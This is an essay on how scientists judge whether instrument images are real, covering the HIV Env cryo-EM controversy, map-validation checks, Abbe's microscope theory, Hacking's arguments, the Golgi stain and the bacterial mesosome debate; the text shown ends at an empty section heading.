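HIV enters human cells using a surface protein called Env. Env is the only target for antibodies that neutralise the virus, so vaccine designers wanted to know its structure. It is a trimer, meaning that it consists of three identical units. *Subunit organization of the membrane-bound HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer* (2012), by Youdong Mao and colleagues, describes a cryo-EM map with a resolution of about 11 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a smaller figure means finer detail.) The map showed a cage with an empty space in the middle. In 2013 the group published a much more detailed map in *PNAS*, with a claimed resolution of about 6 ångströms.

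Other microscopists doubted that the pictures contained any Env, and *PNAS* published their criticisms and a reply. Richard Henderson, who later shared a Nobel Prize for developing cryo-EM, explained how picking particles with a template could turn noise into a plausible three-dimensional map. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* recounts how Marin van Heel demonstrated the effect using micrographs of random noise.

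The group gave a longer technical defence of its approach in Mao, Castillo-Menendez and Sodroski (2013), *Dual-target function validation of single-particle selection from low-contrast cryo-electron micrographs*. They agreed that molecules become hard to tell from noise by eye when the signal-to-noise ratio falls below 0.05, but argued that a computer could still find them. They also agreed that cross-correlation can fit noise to a template. To guard against this, they picked particles by cross-correlation and then aligned the picked images by a different method, maximum likelihood, starting from a picture that did not look like the template. They argued that the second method should not reproduce a match that had arisen only by chance.

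They tested this on 200 simulated micrographs that contained only noise. Using a view of Env as the template, they picked the 20 to 25 best matches among the nearly 17 million positions in each micrograph, which gave 4,485 images. The second method started from one of the noise images, ran for more than 3,000 rounds and never produced anything like the template. They also prepared 4,591 images in the same way from real micrographs of ice without protein. In other simulations, which did contain molecules, they reported that the whole procedure could pick and verify them at signal-to-noise ratios as low as 0.002.

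These were sensible controls. With a featureless starting picture, noise is much more likely to produce an average that looks like noise, so users can see the failure. But the tests could not show that the disputed micrographs contained Env. Users of a method that correctly finds nothing in empty ice and finds molecules in simulations may still be wrong about a third set of pictures. The low figure of 0.002 also needs some caution, because detecting a molecule is easier than working out its orientation. In Heymann's simulations of a small protein, errors in orientation rose sharply as the ratio fell from 0.1 to 0.01, and at 0.01 the maps were hardly better than those made from noise.

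In February 2014 the group released its data, including 670,023 images that are publicly available in EMPIAR's *Low-contrast particle stack for HIV-1 Env gp160 precursor* (2014). Heymann took a smaller released set of 124,478 images and a set of computer-generated noise images, aligned both with the group's final map using all the detail in the map, and built new maps from each. If the released images contained Env, they should have given a better map than the same number of noise images. When Heymann ran this test on images of a limpet's blood protein and of a virus that infects bacteria, the real images did far better than noise.

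The HIV images did no better than noise, except in sets of fewer than 100, where Heymann thought the difference might come from how he had generated the noise. The maps from the HIV images and the maps from noise both gave results consistent with the claimed resolution of 6 ångströms. Because it was unclear whether the molecules should appear light or dark in the pictures, Heymann tried both the final map and its negative, and in both cases the results from the images closely followed those from noise.

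He then aligned the HIV images using only details coarser than 20 ångströms. If the images had contained detail down to 6 ångströms, the finer detail should have appeared in the average even though the alignment hadn't used it. The resulting map showed no detail finer than 18 ångströms. The images therefore gave no good reason to believe the original map, although the ice might still have contained protein whose signal was too faint for either test to detect.

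Other groups soon published structures of Env. Grant reported in *HIV Structural Studies Undermine Prior Work* that three papers from late October 2013 agreed with one another and contradicted the earlier model, and that some scientists wanted the *PNAS* paper retracted. One of the three papers used X-ray crystallography, which doesn't involve aligning noisy pictures with a reference. Another used cryo-EM, and its abstract, which Proteopedia reproduces, places three helices at the core of the trimer, where Mao's model had a cavity. Both cryo-EM structures had a reported resolution of about 6 ångströms despite being very different, so reported resolution is weak evidence that a map is right.

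The later structures alone might not have settled the matter, because they were not of exactly the same molecule. Mao's group had studied Env before an enzyme cuts it into its working parts, with nothing attached, whereas the cryo-EM structure with the three helices had an antibody attached. *Asymmetric conformations of cleaved HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimers*, which the same group published in 2023, found that the cut and uncut forms differ somewhat, with the parts fitting together more tightly in the cut form. But a difference between two forms of Env can't explain why pictures of one of them behave just like noise.

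### Checks that can expose a false map

#### Two halves of the data

The most common check is to divide the images into two halves, make a map from each, and see how well the maps agree. Microscopists measure the agreement by *Fourier shell correlation*, or FSC. They break each map down into waves and compare the waves of similar length, because long waves carry the coarse shape and short ones the fine detail. For each wavelength, the correlation is

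FSC = Σ *F*₁*F*₂* / √(Σ|*F*₁|² × Σ|*F*₂|²)

Here *F*₁ and *F*₂ are complex numbers that give the magnitude and phase of a wave in each map, the star means the complex conjugate, and the sums run over all waves of about that length, in every direction. The FSC is 1 if the maps are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It usually falls as the detail gets finer, and the resolution is the wavelength at which it drops below a threshold. The usual threshold for halves processed separately is 0.143, though many published maps use 0.5.

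The figure of 0.143 is used because it corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the final map and a perfect, noiseless one. It is about 1/7, the FSC one would expect if the noise in each half-map had six times the power of the signal. The final map uses all the data, so its noise has half as much power, or three times that of the signal. Its correlation with the noiseless map would then be √(1/(1 + 3)), or 0.5.

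All this assumes that the two halves have different noise. If a program aligns both halves with the same detailed reference, it selects noise in both that looks like the reference, and the FSC will be high even if the images contain only noise. To prevent this, the program refines each half separately from the beginning, starting from a very blurred map, which microscopists call the "gold standard" procedure. The noise in the two halves should then not match, and false detail should produce a low FSC.

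The gold standard doesn't expose errors that enter both halves from a shared source, such as particle picking. When Mao and colleagues averaged images picked from pure noise, without further alignment, the average reproduced the template used to pick them. If they had divided those images in two, both halves would have contained the template. Applying the same mask, which removes everything outside a chosen outline, to both maps also makes them agree better than they should.

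#### Replacing detail with noise

*High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution* (Chen, McMullan and colleagues, 2013) proposes a test in which researchers replace all detail finer than, say, 10 ångströms in the original images with noise, then repeat the entire analysis. The altered images contain no real information at those finer scales, so any agreement between the half-maps there must come from the processing.

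Researchers can also use the result to correct the original figure. If the FSC at some wavelength is *t* for the original images and *n* for the spoiled ones, the estimate of the true value is (*t* − *n*)/(1 − *n*). For example, if *t* is 0.40 and *n* is 0.25, the estimate is 0.20, which is still above 0.143. If *t* were 0.30 instead, the estimate would be 0.07.

In slides for a 2012 workshop, posted online by NRAMM (an American centre for automated electron microscopy), Henderson showed the test on 43,758 images of an enzyme. No false detail was visible with the gold standard. Chen and colleagues noted that microscopists had still been reluctant to use the available safeguards, because these gave less impressive resolutions.

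Noise substitution tests only the detail that researchers replace with noise. A map can pass at fine detail only if some of that detail is real. But if the map's coarse shape comes from a bad template, the altered images will reproduce that shape too, so the comparison won't reveal that a blurred map has the wrong shape.

#### Pictures from two angles

For the other check, microscopists photograph the molecules twice, tilting the sample by a known angle, such as 10 degrees, between pictures. The program works out each molecule's orientation from each picture separately. If it is finding real molecules, the two orientations should differ by that angle.

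This is hard to achieve by luck. If the program assigned orientations at random to a molecule without symmetry, the rotation between a pair would come within 10 degrees of the correct one only about once in 3,500 pairs. The test doesn't depend on assumptions about the molecule's shape, because the microscopists know the tilt from the sample holder's setting. Heymann notes that it can also reveal whether the map is a mirror image of the molecule, which flattened views alone cannot show.

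Tilted pairs mainly test orientations. A map may be good enough to orient the molecules correctly and still contain noise in its finest details, which researchers may mistake for real structure. Small molecules can also fail the test even when the pictures contain them, because the program makes large errors in orienting them. So a clear success is very good evidence that the pictures contain the molecule, but a failure is harder to interpret.

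#### Comparison with pure noise

Heymann recommends the test he used on the HIV images as a routine check because it takes only a small sample of images and can warn researchers before they start months of processing. It directly measures whether the data do better than noise would. Intermediate results are hard to judge, because in his simulations the maps gradually approached those made from noise as the signal weakened, and he could find no general point at which a map should count as a failure. The test also uses the finished map as its reference, so images of a real molecule might do better than noise even if parts of the map were wrong.

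These checks are worth using together because they miss different things. But rerunning an analysis until the checks come out well weakens them all. Weber's critics thought he had weakened his coincidence counts in the same way, by choosing among thresholds.

### Neural networks that sharpen pictures

Biologists increasingly use neural networks to remove noise from cryo-EM maps and bring out detail. These networks are trained on examples in which the correct structure is already known, and *A labeled dataset for AI-based cryo-EM map enhancement*, published in June 2025, supplies such examples. The approach is reasonable because proteins have many features in common. A blurred rod of the right width in a map is probably a helix, and a network trained on thousands of helices can draw it clearly.

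The same knowledge can also lead a network to draw an ordinary helix where a protein has an unusual loop, or where the data contain only noise. A conventional average would be blurred there, so biologists would know to be careful. The network can remove the blur without removing the uncertainty, and its mistake may look as sharp as its correct results. Similarly, a tool that describes an AI system's internal activity in words can be fluent and wrong. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Balanov and colleagues warn that the Einstein effect may also arise when neural networks match images by their features.

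Comparing two halves of the data is little help if the same network has processed both. Suppose each half-map has a faint smudge in the same place and the network turns both smudges into the same helix. The Fourier shell correlation (FSC) between the half-maps will go up, even though there is no new information about the molecule. Measuring the FSC before using the network avoids this, but then it doesn't measure the reliability of the detail that the network added.

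A better test would be to delete a helix from known structures or replace it with something unusual, simulate noisy maps of the altered molecules, and see whether the network puts the helix back. The Event Horizon Telescope researchers did something similar when they left the disc out while choosing their settings. Researchers could also feed the network maps made from pure noise, or train several networks on different examples and flag the places where they disagree. But if all the networks learned from the same public collection of proteins, they might well all make the same mistake.

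Light microscopists have a similar problem with techniques that show details too small for an ordinary light microscope. *AI analysis of super-resolution microscopy* (Nabi, Cardoen and colleagues, 2024) points out that new discoveries by definition lack ground truth, and that even experts find it hard to say what is real in these images. It suggests training networks on labels that people can trust, such as whether a cell has a particular mutation, instead of asking experts to mark every structure, which would teach the network the experts' guesses. The network then has to find what distinguishes the two groups, and researchers compare its findings with existing biological knowledge. This comparison is good at catching findings that look strange, but it can miss the mistakes of a network that has learned what cells or proteins normally look like, because those mistakes tend to look normal.

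## Understanding how the instrument works

Users who know how an instrument works can sometimes predict errors that look normal in its output. A record of accurate readings is little help in predicting these errors once conditions change. If a thermometer has been right for years at temperatures between 0 and 30°C, its owner has good reason to trust it at 20°C, but she can't tell from the record what will happen at −50°C. If she knows that it contains mercury, which freezes at about −39°C, she can predict that it won't work at that temperature.

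Theory also helps people correct errors. A simple glass lens focuses red and blue light at different distances, so someone using an early microscope might see a sharp red image with a blue smear over it. Opticians can largely cancel this error by combining two lenses of different kinds of glass, if they know how strongly each glass bends each colour.

People also need theory to judge whether two methods share a source of error. Hacking's argument about the dots in blood platelets depends on the electron microscope and the fluorescence microscope being different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the objection that nobody can justifiably call them different without a theory of light and of microscopes. It replies that the argument still holds, because different kinds of apparatus have different systematic errors and so are very unlikely to produce the same artifact. That seems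 right, but people have to know roughly how both instruments work to be confident that their errors differ, unless they can try both on many samples with known contents.

### Abbe's theory of the light microscope

A microscope does not show fine detail the way a powerful magnifying glass would, with dark patches where the specimen absorbs light and bright patches where light gets through. In 1873 Abbe, who worked for Carl Zeiss's optical firm in Jena, explained why.

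Light waves spread out when they pass through narrow gaps, which physicists call diffraction. A grating of fine parallel lines splits light into separate beams. One goes straight on. On each side of it a first-order beam leaves at an angle, a second-order beam leaves at a steeper angle, and so on. The closer the lines, the steeper the angles:

*n* × *d* × sin θ = *m* × λ

Here *d* is the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength of the light in air, and *n* is the refractive index of the medium between the specimen and the lens (1 for air). The beam of order *m* leaves at an angle θ to the beam that passes straight through.

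The beams that reach the lens interfere to form the image. The straight beam alone would give an evenly lit field with no lines. To show the lines, the lens must also catch at least one first-order beam. If the lines are so close together that the first-order beams miss the lens, the detail is lost, and further magnification only enlarges the blur.

Microscopists can resolve the finest lines by tilting the light so that the straight beam enters at one edge of the lens and a first-order beam enters at the opposite edge. If α is the steepest angle at which light can enter the lens, the smallest spacing it can resolve is then

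*d* = λ / (2 × *n* × sin α)

Green light has a wavelength of about 550 nanometres, and sin α is about 0.95 for a very good lens. In air, the smallest spacing is therefore 550 / (2 × 0.95), or about 289 nanometres. A drop of oil with a refractive index of 1.5 between the specimen and the lens reduces this to about 193 nanometres, if the lens accepts light at the same angle.

Successfully imaging larger objects would never have revealed this limit. Abbe's theory also predicts an error that a viewer could not detect from the image alone. If someone blocks the first-order beams behind the lens but lets the second-order beams through, the image will show sharp lines at half the grating's true spacing. Ordinary users don't block beams this way, but the example shows that a sharp line in the image may not correspond to a line in the specimen.

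### Trusting a picture without the right theory

In *Microscopes*, Hacking argues that philosophers exaggerate how much understanding a microscope matters to the people who use it. Making a microscope requires theory, he says, but "you do not need theory to use one". For example, interference-contrast microscopes put lopsided fringes around objects. Theory explains the fringes, but users can learn from practice to disregard them. Most biologists don't know enough optics to satisfy a physicist, but they can usually tell a structure in a cell from a fault in the preparation.

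Hacking's historical evidence is that before Abbe, people rightly believed much of what they saw through microscopes, although their theory of how microscopes work was wrong. Theory was not essential for making good microscopes either. English makers worked mostly by trial and error, taking only a few ideas from Abbe, and as late as 1910 their best instruments resolved detail as well as Zeiss's or better.

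Microscopists before Abbe also got some things wrong. As late as the 1860s they were seriously debating whether certain globules, which turned out to be artifacts, were part of living matter. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow a microscope in his laboratory, which Hacking considers perfectly sensible given the instruments of the time.

Abbe's theory helps explain why his predecessors were often right. If lines are 20 micrometres apart, roughly the size of many cells, the first-order beams leave at an angle of only 1.6 degrees, and a good lens can catch more than thirty orders on each side. The image is then very close to what the older theory predicts. The two theories' predictions differ greatly only for details nearly as small as the wavelength of light, and few early microscopes were good enough for this difference to matter.

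#### The field emission microscope

Hacking's other example is the field emission microscope, which he learned about from the philosopher Heinz Post. It has no lenses. A high voltage pulls electrons out of a very sharp metal tip, and they fly outwards to a screen, where they form a greatly magnified map of where they left the tip. Molecules on the tip produce patterns on the screen.

Physicists took some of these pictures to confirm that benzene molecules are rings of six carbon atoms, as the chemist August Kekulé had proposed in 1865. They first thought they were seeing something like the molecules' shadows, but later decided that diffraction had produced the pictures. They trusted the pictures just as much after changing their explanation, and Hacking thinks only someone with a philosophy dominated by theory would see this as a confidence trick.

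More recent work makes the example much less reassuring. Yanagisawa, Bohn and colleagues (2022) note in *Field emission microscope for a single fullerene molecule* that physicists first saw strange patterns such as clover leaves seventy years earlier but never settled what they were, or even whether a pattern came from one molecule or a cluster. One earlier account treated each spot in pictures of oxygen as a single atom.

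According to an abstract in the programme of iCHSTM (2013), a congress on the history of science, X-ray work had already shown that molecules of phthalocyanine, a blue pigment, are shaped like a four-leaf clover when Erwin Müller reported seeing them with a field emission microscope in 1950. A clover pattern on the microscope's screen could therefore easily be taken for a picture of the molecule. But Yanagisawa's group got crosses and two-leaf patterns from fullerenes, which are nearly spherical molecules of 60 carbon atoms. *Field emission microscope for a single fullerene molecule* adds that the patterns look the same for other molecules. It suggests that they reflect the molecular orbitals (the wave patterns electrons can have in a molecule) that the electrons pass through on their way out. If so, a clover pattern is poor evidence that the molecule on the microscope's tip has that shape.

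The group's later experiments support the same conclusion. Yanagisawa, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Photon-energy-programmable subnanometric electron birth-site control*, used laser pulses to release electrons from a single fullerene. Two close photon energies, 2.99 and 3.18 electronvolts, produced different patterns, one an oval ring and the other two separate lobes. The researchers could switch repeatedly between the patterns, so they had not damaged the molecule, and changing the brightness or polarisation of the light did not alter the patterns. They could reproduce both patterns by adding up the contributions of several orbitals, with different orbitals dominating at each energy.

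The old pictures might still have been right about rings, because neither study tested anthracene, which was Post's example, and the older microscopes used no laser. But people's continued belief in the pictures is weak evidence that they were correct. *Microscopes* is much more convincing about dense bodies, because biologists could look for them with another instrument. For many years, physicists had few other instruments that could show them a single molecule, so they had few ways to learn from practice which features to ignore.

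*Instruments in Scientific Practice* distinguishes between an instrument's readings and what they mean. When scientists change their theory of the instrument, the readings stay the same, but their meaning may change. The field emission pictures stayed the same when the theory changed. Whether they showed the shape of a molecule was a question about meaning, and more pictures of the same kind would not have answered it.

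### What is known about the Golgi stain

The Golgi stain also supports Hacking's view. Bechtel uses it as an example of a technique that researchers relied on for a century without understanding it. Golgi introduced the method in 1873, hardening brain tissue with potassium dichromate and then soaking it in silver nitrate, which leaves a dark deposit in some cells. McMurray (2020), in *How a Tissue Stain Revolutionized Neuroscience*, reports that the method stains 1 to 5% of neurons "for unknown reasons". If it had stained every neuron, the tissue would have been a black tangle. *Cajal and the discovery of the Golgi method* explains that anatomists could instead see single cells in full, classify them, follow their long fibres, and look for places where they might touch.

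Chemists now understand part of the process. *The acidophilic nature of neuronal Golgi impregnation* describes an experiment in which researchers soaked slices of rat brain in different salts before adding silver nitrate. With dichromate in a slightly acidic solution (pH 6), the stain filled the neurons evenly. In a neutral solution (pH 7), it filled them only partly and collected around the nucleus. Phosphate gave the same two results, so the method doesn't depend on chromium. Chloride and nitrate produced no staining at either pH. The study suggests that singly charged negative ions containing hydrogen take the stain into the cell. This helps explain how neurons turn black, but not why the method stains only some of them.

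There is also evidence that the stain does not mark cells purely at random. *Developmental, time-of-day, and stimulus-specific Golgi-Cox staining patterns*, a 2025 preprint on mice, reports that the number of stained cells depends on the neurons' maturity, the time of day, and the animal's recent experience. Mice treated the same way gave similar numbers. De Luca (2026), in *Back to the future*, still describes the stained cells as "apparently random", but lists many influences on the result, including temperature, species and the cells' metabolic activity. In De Luca's samples, the stain clearly showed the cerebellum's large Purkinje cells but no granule cells, which are by far the most numerous neurons there.

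This casts little doubt on the shapes of the neurons that anatomists drew, but it matters more when researchers use the stain to compare groups of animals. Suppose that active neurons have 12 spines (small projections that receive signals) along a given length, and quiet neurons have 8. In untreated mice, the stain labels equal numbers of each, so the average is 10. If a drug makes the stain label three active neurons for every quiet one, the average will rise to 11, although no neuron has grown a new spine. A researcher who assumed that the stain labels neurons at random would conclude that the drug had changed the neurons.

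### Menter's crystals

Someone can see the shape of a Golgi-stained neuron without knowing any chemistry. But nobody could have interpreted the electron microscope pictures of crystals that James Menter published in 1956 just by looking at them.

A crystal is made of regular sheets of atoms or molecules. In an *edge dislocation*, one sheet stops partway through the crystal. The neighbouring sheets can then slip past one another a row at a time, which takes far less force than moving a whole sheet at once, just as it is easier to move a heavy carpet by pushing a wrinkle across it. *Electron Microscopy of Crystal Lattices* (1957) recounts that G. I. Taylor's work in 1934 had convinced physicists that such defects explain why metals are much weaker than theory predicts for perfect crystals, though no one had observed the defects directly.

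The sheets of atoms in most metals were too close together for the electron microscopes of the time to resolve. Menter therefore used copper and platinum phthalocyanine, whose large molecules form sheets about 12 ångströms apart. His pictures showed fine parallel lines, and in some places a line ended, as it should at an edge dislocation.

Menter explained the lines as an interference pattern rather than simply shadows of the sheets. He applied Abbe's theory to electrons, which behave as waves, as light does. The crystal sends some electrons straight on and diffracts others into a first-order beam, and the two beams form stripes by interfering where they recombine. The theory also explained how a microscope with poor lenses could show such fine detail. The diffracted beam from a small crystal passes through only a narrow zone of the lens, so the lens distorts it very little. Without an explanation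 like this, a physicist would have had no good reason to think that a break in the stripes meant a break in the sheets.

Menter's reasoning looks circular, because he needed a theory of the microscope to read the pictures as evidence for dislocations, and he also treated the success of the pictures as support for that theory. Chalmers (2003), in *The Theory-Dependence of the Use of Instruments in Science*, studied this early work on dislocations and accepted that it depended on theory, but concluded that a strong case could still be made for the results, the theory of dislocations and the theory of the instrument all at the same time. Creţu (2022), in *Perspectival Instruments*, quotes Chalmers as saying that scientists can sometimes exploit the interdependence of theory and data "in a way that confounds rather than aids the sceptic".

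The argument is not circular because the pictures could have contradicted either theory. If Menter had misunderstood how the microscope formed its image, the stripes might have had the wrong spacing. He measured it as 12.0 ± 0.2 ångströms, and X-rays gave 11.94. Where a crystal was slightly bent, the stripes curved to match its outer surface. Abbe's theory also does not imply that crystals contain dislocations, and it predicts unbroken stripes for a perfect crystal.

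One result can support two theories at once. Suppose a physicist thinks that the theory of the instrument has a probability of 0.8 and the theory of dislocations 0.7, independently of each other. If both are true, the chance of seeing broken stripes of the right kind is 0.9; otherwise it is 0.1. Seeing them raises the probability of the first theory to 0.96 and of the second to 0.95. Not seeing them would lower the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.40.

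Some rival explanations remain, such as a disturbance that breaks the stripes but not the sheets. Partly for this reason, it helped that Hirsch, Horne and Whelan published observations of dislocations moving in aluminium in the same year.

### When the instrument assumes what it is testing

Some instruments depend on the theory under test much more directly. A mercury thermometer with evenly spaced marks, for example, can't test whether mercury expands evenly, because on its own scale the mercury always rises one division per degree.

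Creţu describes a solution that Allan Franklin and colleagues proposed in 1989. They suggested calibrating the doubtful instrument against a trusted one by measuring something whose theory doesn't overlap with that of either instrument. For example, a physicist could correct a mercury thermometer against an air thermometer and then use the mercury thermometer to study mercury, provided she had reason to trust the air thermometer, as Regnault did.

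Zeno Swijtink discusses a harder case in *Theory of the Apparatus and Theory of the Phenomena* (1990). Because the beam in low-dose electron microscopy is so weak, a single exposure usually doesn't give an interpretable image, so a computer combines many exposures. Some programs start from an informed guess at the specimen's structure and use the exposures to correct it step by step. This makes the guess, which belongs to the theory of the specimen, part of the instrument. As the averaged pictures of Einstein show, a program can also produce its starting picture from pure noise.

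Swijtink proposes a Bayesian criterion for when an experiment tests the theory of the apparatus rather than the theory of the phenomena, and describes strategies for making sure that scientists can still test the latter. To illustrate the general use of probabilities for this, suppose the chance of getting the expected image is again 0.9 if both theories are true and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose also that the theory of the apparatus has a probability of 0.95 and the theory of the specimen 0.5. If the expected image doesn't appear, the first probability falls only to 0.91 but the second falls to 0.13, so the failure counts mostly against the theory of the specimen. If the starting probabilities were swapped, it would count mostly against the theory of the apparatus.

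A successful result is informative only if the program would probably have produced a different image from a different specimen. Suppose a biologist thinks the probability that a specimen contains an expected structure is 0.5, and the processed image shows the structure 90% of the time when it is there. If the image also shows it 10% of the time when it is absent, seeing it raises the probability to 0.9. If the program's starting guess increases that false rate to 60%, the probability rises only to 0.6. At 90%, even a clear image of the structure provides no evidence that it is there.

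Researchers may still be able to use an image to test a theory even if they used that theory to process the image. But they have to find out how strongly the starting guess affects the result. They can start the program from several guesses, including one they know is wrong, and see whether the exposures still lead it to the same structure. They can also run it on exposures with no specimen, as Mao's group did with empty ice.

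### How much theory people need

An anatomist can learn the shape of a neuron from a Golgi stain without knowing how the stain works. Knowing how it works could still help her make the stain more dependable or colour the cells she wants. To find out how common that kind of neuron is, she needs at least to know which cells the stain tends to colour, though she could learn this by counting the cells with another method.

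People need theory when they have no such method and can't take the output at face value, as with Menter's stripes. Theory is also hard to do without in particle physics. Creţu cites Pierre-Hugues Beauchemin's argument that some measurements with the ATLAS detector at CERN would not count as observations without theory, because physicists need it to infer what happened in a collision from the detector's signals.

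A mistaken theory does no harm if it leads people to the same conclusion as the correct one, as the old theory of the microscope did for large structures. It can also be harmless if users ignore it and rely on good tests. But it can do a lot of damage by persuading people that an improvement is impossible. Isaac Newton wrote that nobody could make lenses free of colour errors. According to *Microscopes*, this is why no one tried very hard to make microscopes without them, even though by 1758 lens makers had found a way to correct the errors by combining two kinds of glass. Theory had also convinced people that the beam of an electron microscope would burn up the specimen almost at once, but its inventors built it anyway.

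## When the grounds conflicted: the bacterial mesosome

The mesosome was a bag of folded membrane that electron microscopists first saw inside bacteria in 1953. By the mid-1980s most of them had dismissed it as an artifact. In between, laboratories reproduced it easily and saw it in bacteria prepared in several ways, and biologists proposed many functions for it.

### A membrane in the middle of the cell

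A light microscope shows very little of the inside of a bacterium. An electron microscope shows more, but the specimen has to sit in a vacuum. Microscopists therefore killed and hardened the bacteria with a chemical fixative, usually osmium tetroxide, embedded them in resin and cut them into very thin slices.

In slices of this kind, G. B. Chapman and J. Hillier saw dense "peripheral bodies" in *Bacillus cereus*. The bodies lay close to where a dividing cell was building a new wall, so Chapman and Hillier suspected that these bodies helped build it. Better fixation methods in 1958 made such pictures much more reproducible. Two years later Philip Fitz-James described a membranous body in the middle of a *Bacillus* cell and called it a mesosome, or "middle body". Woutera van Iterson preferred "chondrioid" because she supposed it was the bacterial equivalent of a mitochondrion, which supplies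 larger cells with energy. In 1965 Voelz wrote in *Formation and Structure of Mesosomes in Myxococcus xanthus* that these structures "seem to be ubiquitous in bacterial species".

Biologists suggested that mesosomes produced energy, copied and separated DNA, secreted substances, fixed nitrogen or helped to form spores. Higgins and Daneo-Moore, in *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells* (1974), note that most of these suggestions were based on the location and number of mesosomes. The DNA idea was particularly attractive. In 1963 François Jacob and colleagues had proposed that a bacterium's DNA is attached to its membrane, and that the two copies move apart as new membrane grows between them. In slices of *Bacillus subtilis*, mesosomes seemed to connect the DNA to the membrane. Antoinette Ryter developed a model in which the mesosome divided in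 two, allowing the copies to separate.

Mesosomes therefore did well on the three signs that Bechtel found biologists relied on. The pictures were definite and repeatable, different techniques seemed to agree, and the structure suited a theory that people already found plausible. But nobody managed to isolate mesosomes convincingly, the way Claude had isolated microsomes. Biologists knew of no enzyme or other substance that occurred only in mesosomes, so they had no good way to tell whether they had purified any.

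### Cells frozen without a fixative

Nanne Nanninga, who worked in van Iterson's laboratory, began studying *B. subtilis* in about 1967 with a new technique called freeze-fracture. The microscopist freezes living cells, breaks them open in a vacuum, coats the broken surface with metal, and examines the metal replica in an electron microscope. The technique requires no chemical fixative, and its inventors had found that yeast cells could go on growing after being frozen and thawed. This was good evidence, independent of any observations of mesosomes, that freezing did the cells little harm.

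The replicas were hard to interpret. The inventors thought a break ran along one side of a membrane or the other, but Daniel Branton argued that it split the membrane down the middle. Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’*, recalls checking this by making replicas of both halves of a broken specimen. To find the two halves of one bacterium, he searched enlarged photographs spread across the library floor. He also cut thin slices of cells he had already fractured, and both tests supported Branton.

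Freeze-fracture seemed at first to confirm that mesosomes were real. Nanninga's 1968 paper, *Structural Features of Mesosomes*, describes the envelope of mesosomes in *B. subtilis* and how it differs from the cell's outer membrane. But he later came to doubt them. In 1971 he reported finding only a few mesosomes in young cells he had frozen without fixing, and many in cells he had treated with osmium tetroxide before freezing.

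He offered two readings of this result. Fixation might create mesosomes by disturbing how the cell produces membrane, or mesosomes might exist in living cells but become visible only after fixation stabilises them. Looking at more cells would not have helped him choose. If a biologist thought the two readings equally probable, and gave Nanninga's result a 0.9 chance under each, the readings would still be equally probable after the result was known.

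Nanninga privately favoured the view that mesosomes were an artifact, but he ended the 1971 paper by saying only that "some care is needed" in drawing conclusions about them from fixed cells. He remembers his talks on the subject meeting "disbelief and sometimes outspoken hostility". According to *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a memoir by another member of the laboratory, van Iterson thought the contact between mesosomes and DNA confirmed Jacob's model, while Nanninga was sceptical.

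### Counting mesosomes in *Streptococcus faecalis*

Michael Higgins and Lolita Daneo-Moore of Temple University set out to test Nanninga's readings on a different bacterium, *Streptococcus faecalis*. They looked for cells that had split lengthwise through the middle, examined at least 50 for most treatments, and recorded what percentage of them contained a mesosome. They used osmium tetroxide and another common fixative, glutaraldehyde. They also tried adding glycerol, which protects cells during freezing. Their main results from freeze-fracture were:

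| Treatment before freezing | Without glycerol | With 20% glycerol |
|---|---|---|
| Unfixed, kept at 37°C | 2% | 27% |
| Unfixed, chilled over ice | 6% | 50% |
| Fixed in glutaraldehyde | 72% | 63% |
| Fixed in osmium tetroxide | 65% | 55% |

Without glycerol, an average of 5.3% of unfixed cells showed mesosomes, about 92% fewer than among fixed cells. This agreed with Nanninga's finding in another species. But Higgins and Daneo-Moore concluded that mesosomes were real and that freeze-fracture usually failed to show them in unfixed cells. A break that follows the surface of a mesosome exposes a curved sheet that is easy to recognise. They suggested that in unfixed cells the break usually goes straight across the mesosome, leaving an edge that looks like the rest of the cell's contents.

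They had four arguments, which vary a good deal in strength.

The first was that fixation stopped the cell from making anything. They fed cells radioactive ingredients of DNA, RNA and protein, added a fixative, and measured the labelled material 30 minutes later. In glutaraldehyde the amount had changed by at most 2%, whereas untreated cells at the same temperature would have increased theirs by nearly a quarter. Osmium tetroxide also halted growth, though the figures were more scattered, and both fixatives stopped cells from building glycerol into their membranes.

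This is good evidence against the mechanism that Nanninga had proposed, but Higgins and Daneo-Moore had ruled out only one of the ways a fixative could make a mesosome. A cell can also acquire folds without making new membrane, if its contents shrink and the membrane around them doesn't. A sphere that loses a tenth of its volume has about 7% more surface than it needs. A 2021 paper on folded membranes, *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures Induced by the Membrane Domain of HMG-CoA Reductase*, cites a study of a similar effect in human cells, in which fixation shrank small compartments called endosomes without shortening the membrane around them.

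Their strongest argument came from glycerol. In chilled cells it raised the count from 6% to 50% without any fixative, and most of these mesosomes were attached to the new dividing wall, as in fixed cells. They took this to mean that glycerol, like fixation, makes the break more likely to follow a membrane's surface. But glycerol might also have disturbed the cells enough to fold their membranes. If glycerol and glutaraldehyde encourage breaks along membranes in general, the same should happen in the cell's outer membrane, but they checked and found no difference there. They suggested that mesosome membrane may have a different composition and so react differently. That was possible, and one earlier study had found such a difference, but the suggestion let them keep an explanation that had just failed a test.

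They also argued that mesosomes must be real because their size depended on the cell's physiology. In their earlier experiments, antibiotics had changed that size. Chloramphenicol, which blocks protein production, made the average mesosome 1.8 times as large in thin slices of glutaraldehyde-fixed cells. But artifacts can depend on physiology too. Flash photographs, for example, show larger red pupils when people's pupils are wide open, even though the pupils aren't red. If a drug left a cell with more membrane, or a weaker membrane, a fixative could produce bigger folds.

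Their last argument was that slices and fractures gave matching counts. Mesosomes appeared 78% of the time in slices of glutaraldehyde-fixed cells and 72% of the time in fractures. Seven earlier experiments with slices had averaged 75%, give or take 5. The agreement shows that slicing did not produce the mesosomes, but not whether the fixative did, since both sets of cells had been treated with it.

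The notes to their table support the poor-visibility explanation better than some of these arguments do. The 65% figure for osmium-fixed cells comes from their best fractures. In most experiments it was only 8 to 14%, because the cells broke badly and their contents looked smeared. Slices of cells fixed the same way showed mesosomes about two-thirds of the time. So freeze-fracture could miss most of the mesosomes in a sample, at least when the cells broke badly, and a low count in unfixed cells did not prove that mesosomes were absent.

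Neither chance nor the microscope was the problem in any of these counts. Higgins and Daneo-Moore calibrated their microscope every day with a copy of a finely ruled grating, much as one could with Hacking's grid. This checked the magnification but could not have revealed whether the bacteria had changed before they reached the microscope.

### Sections of frozen cells

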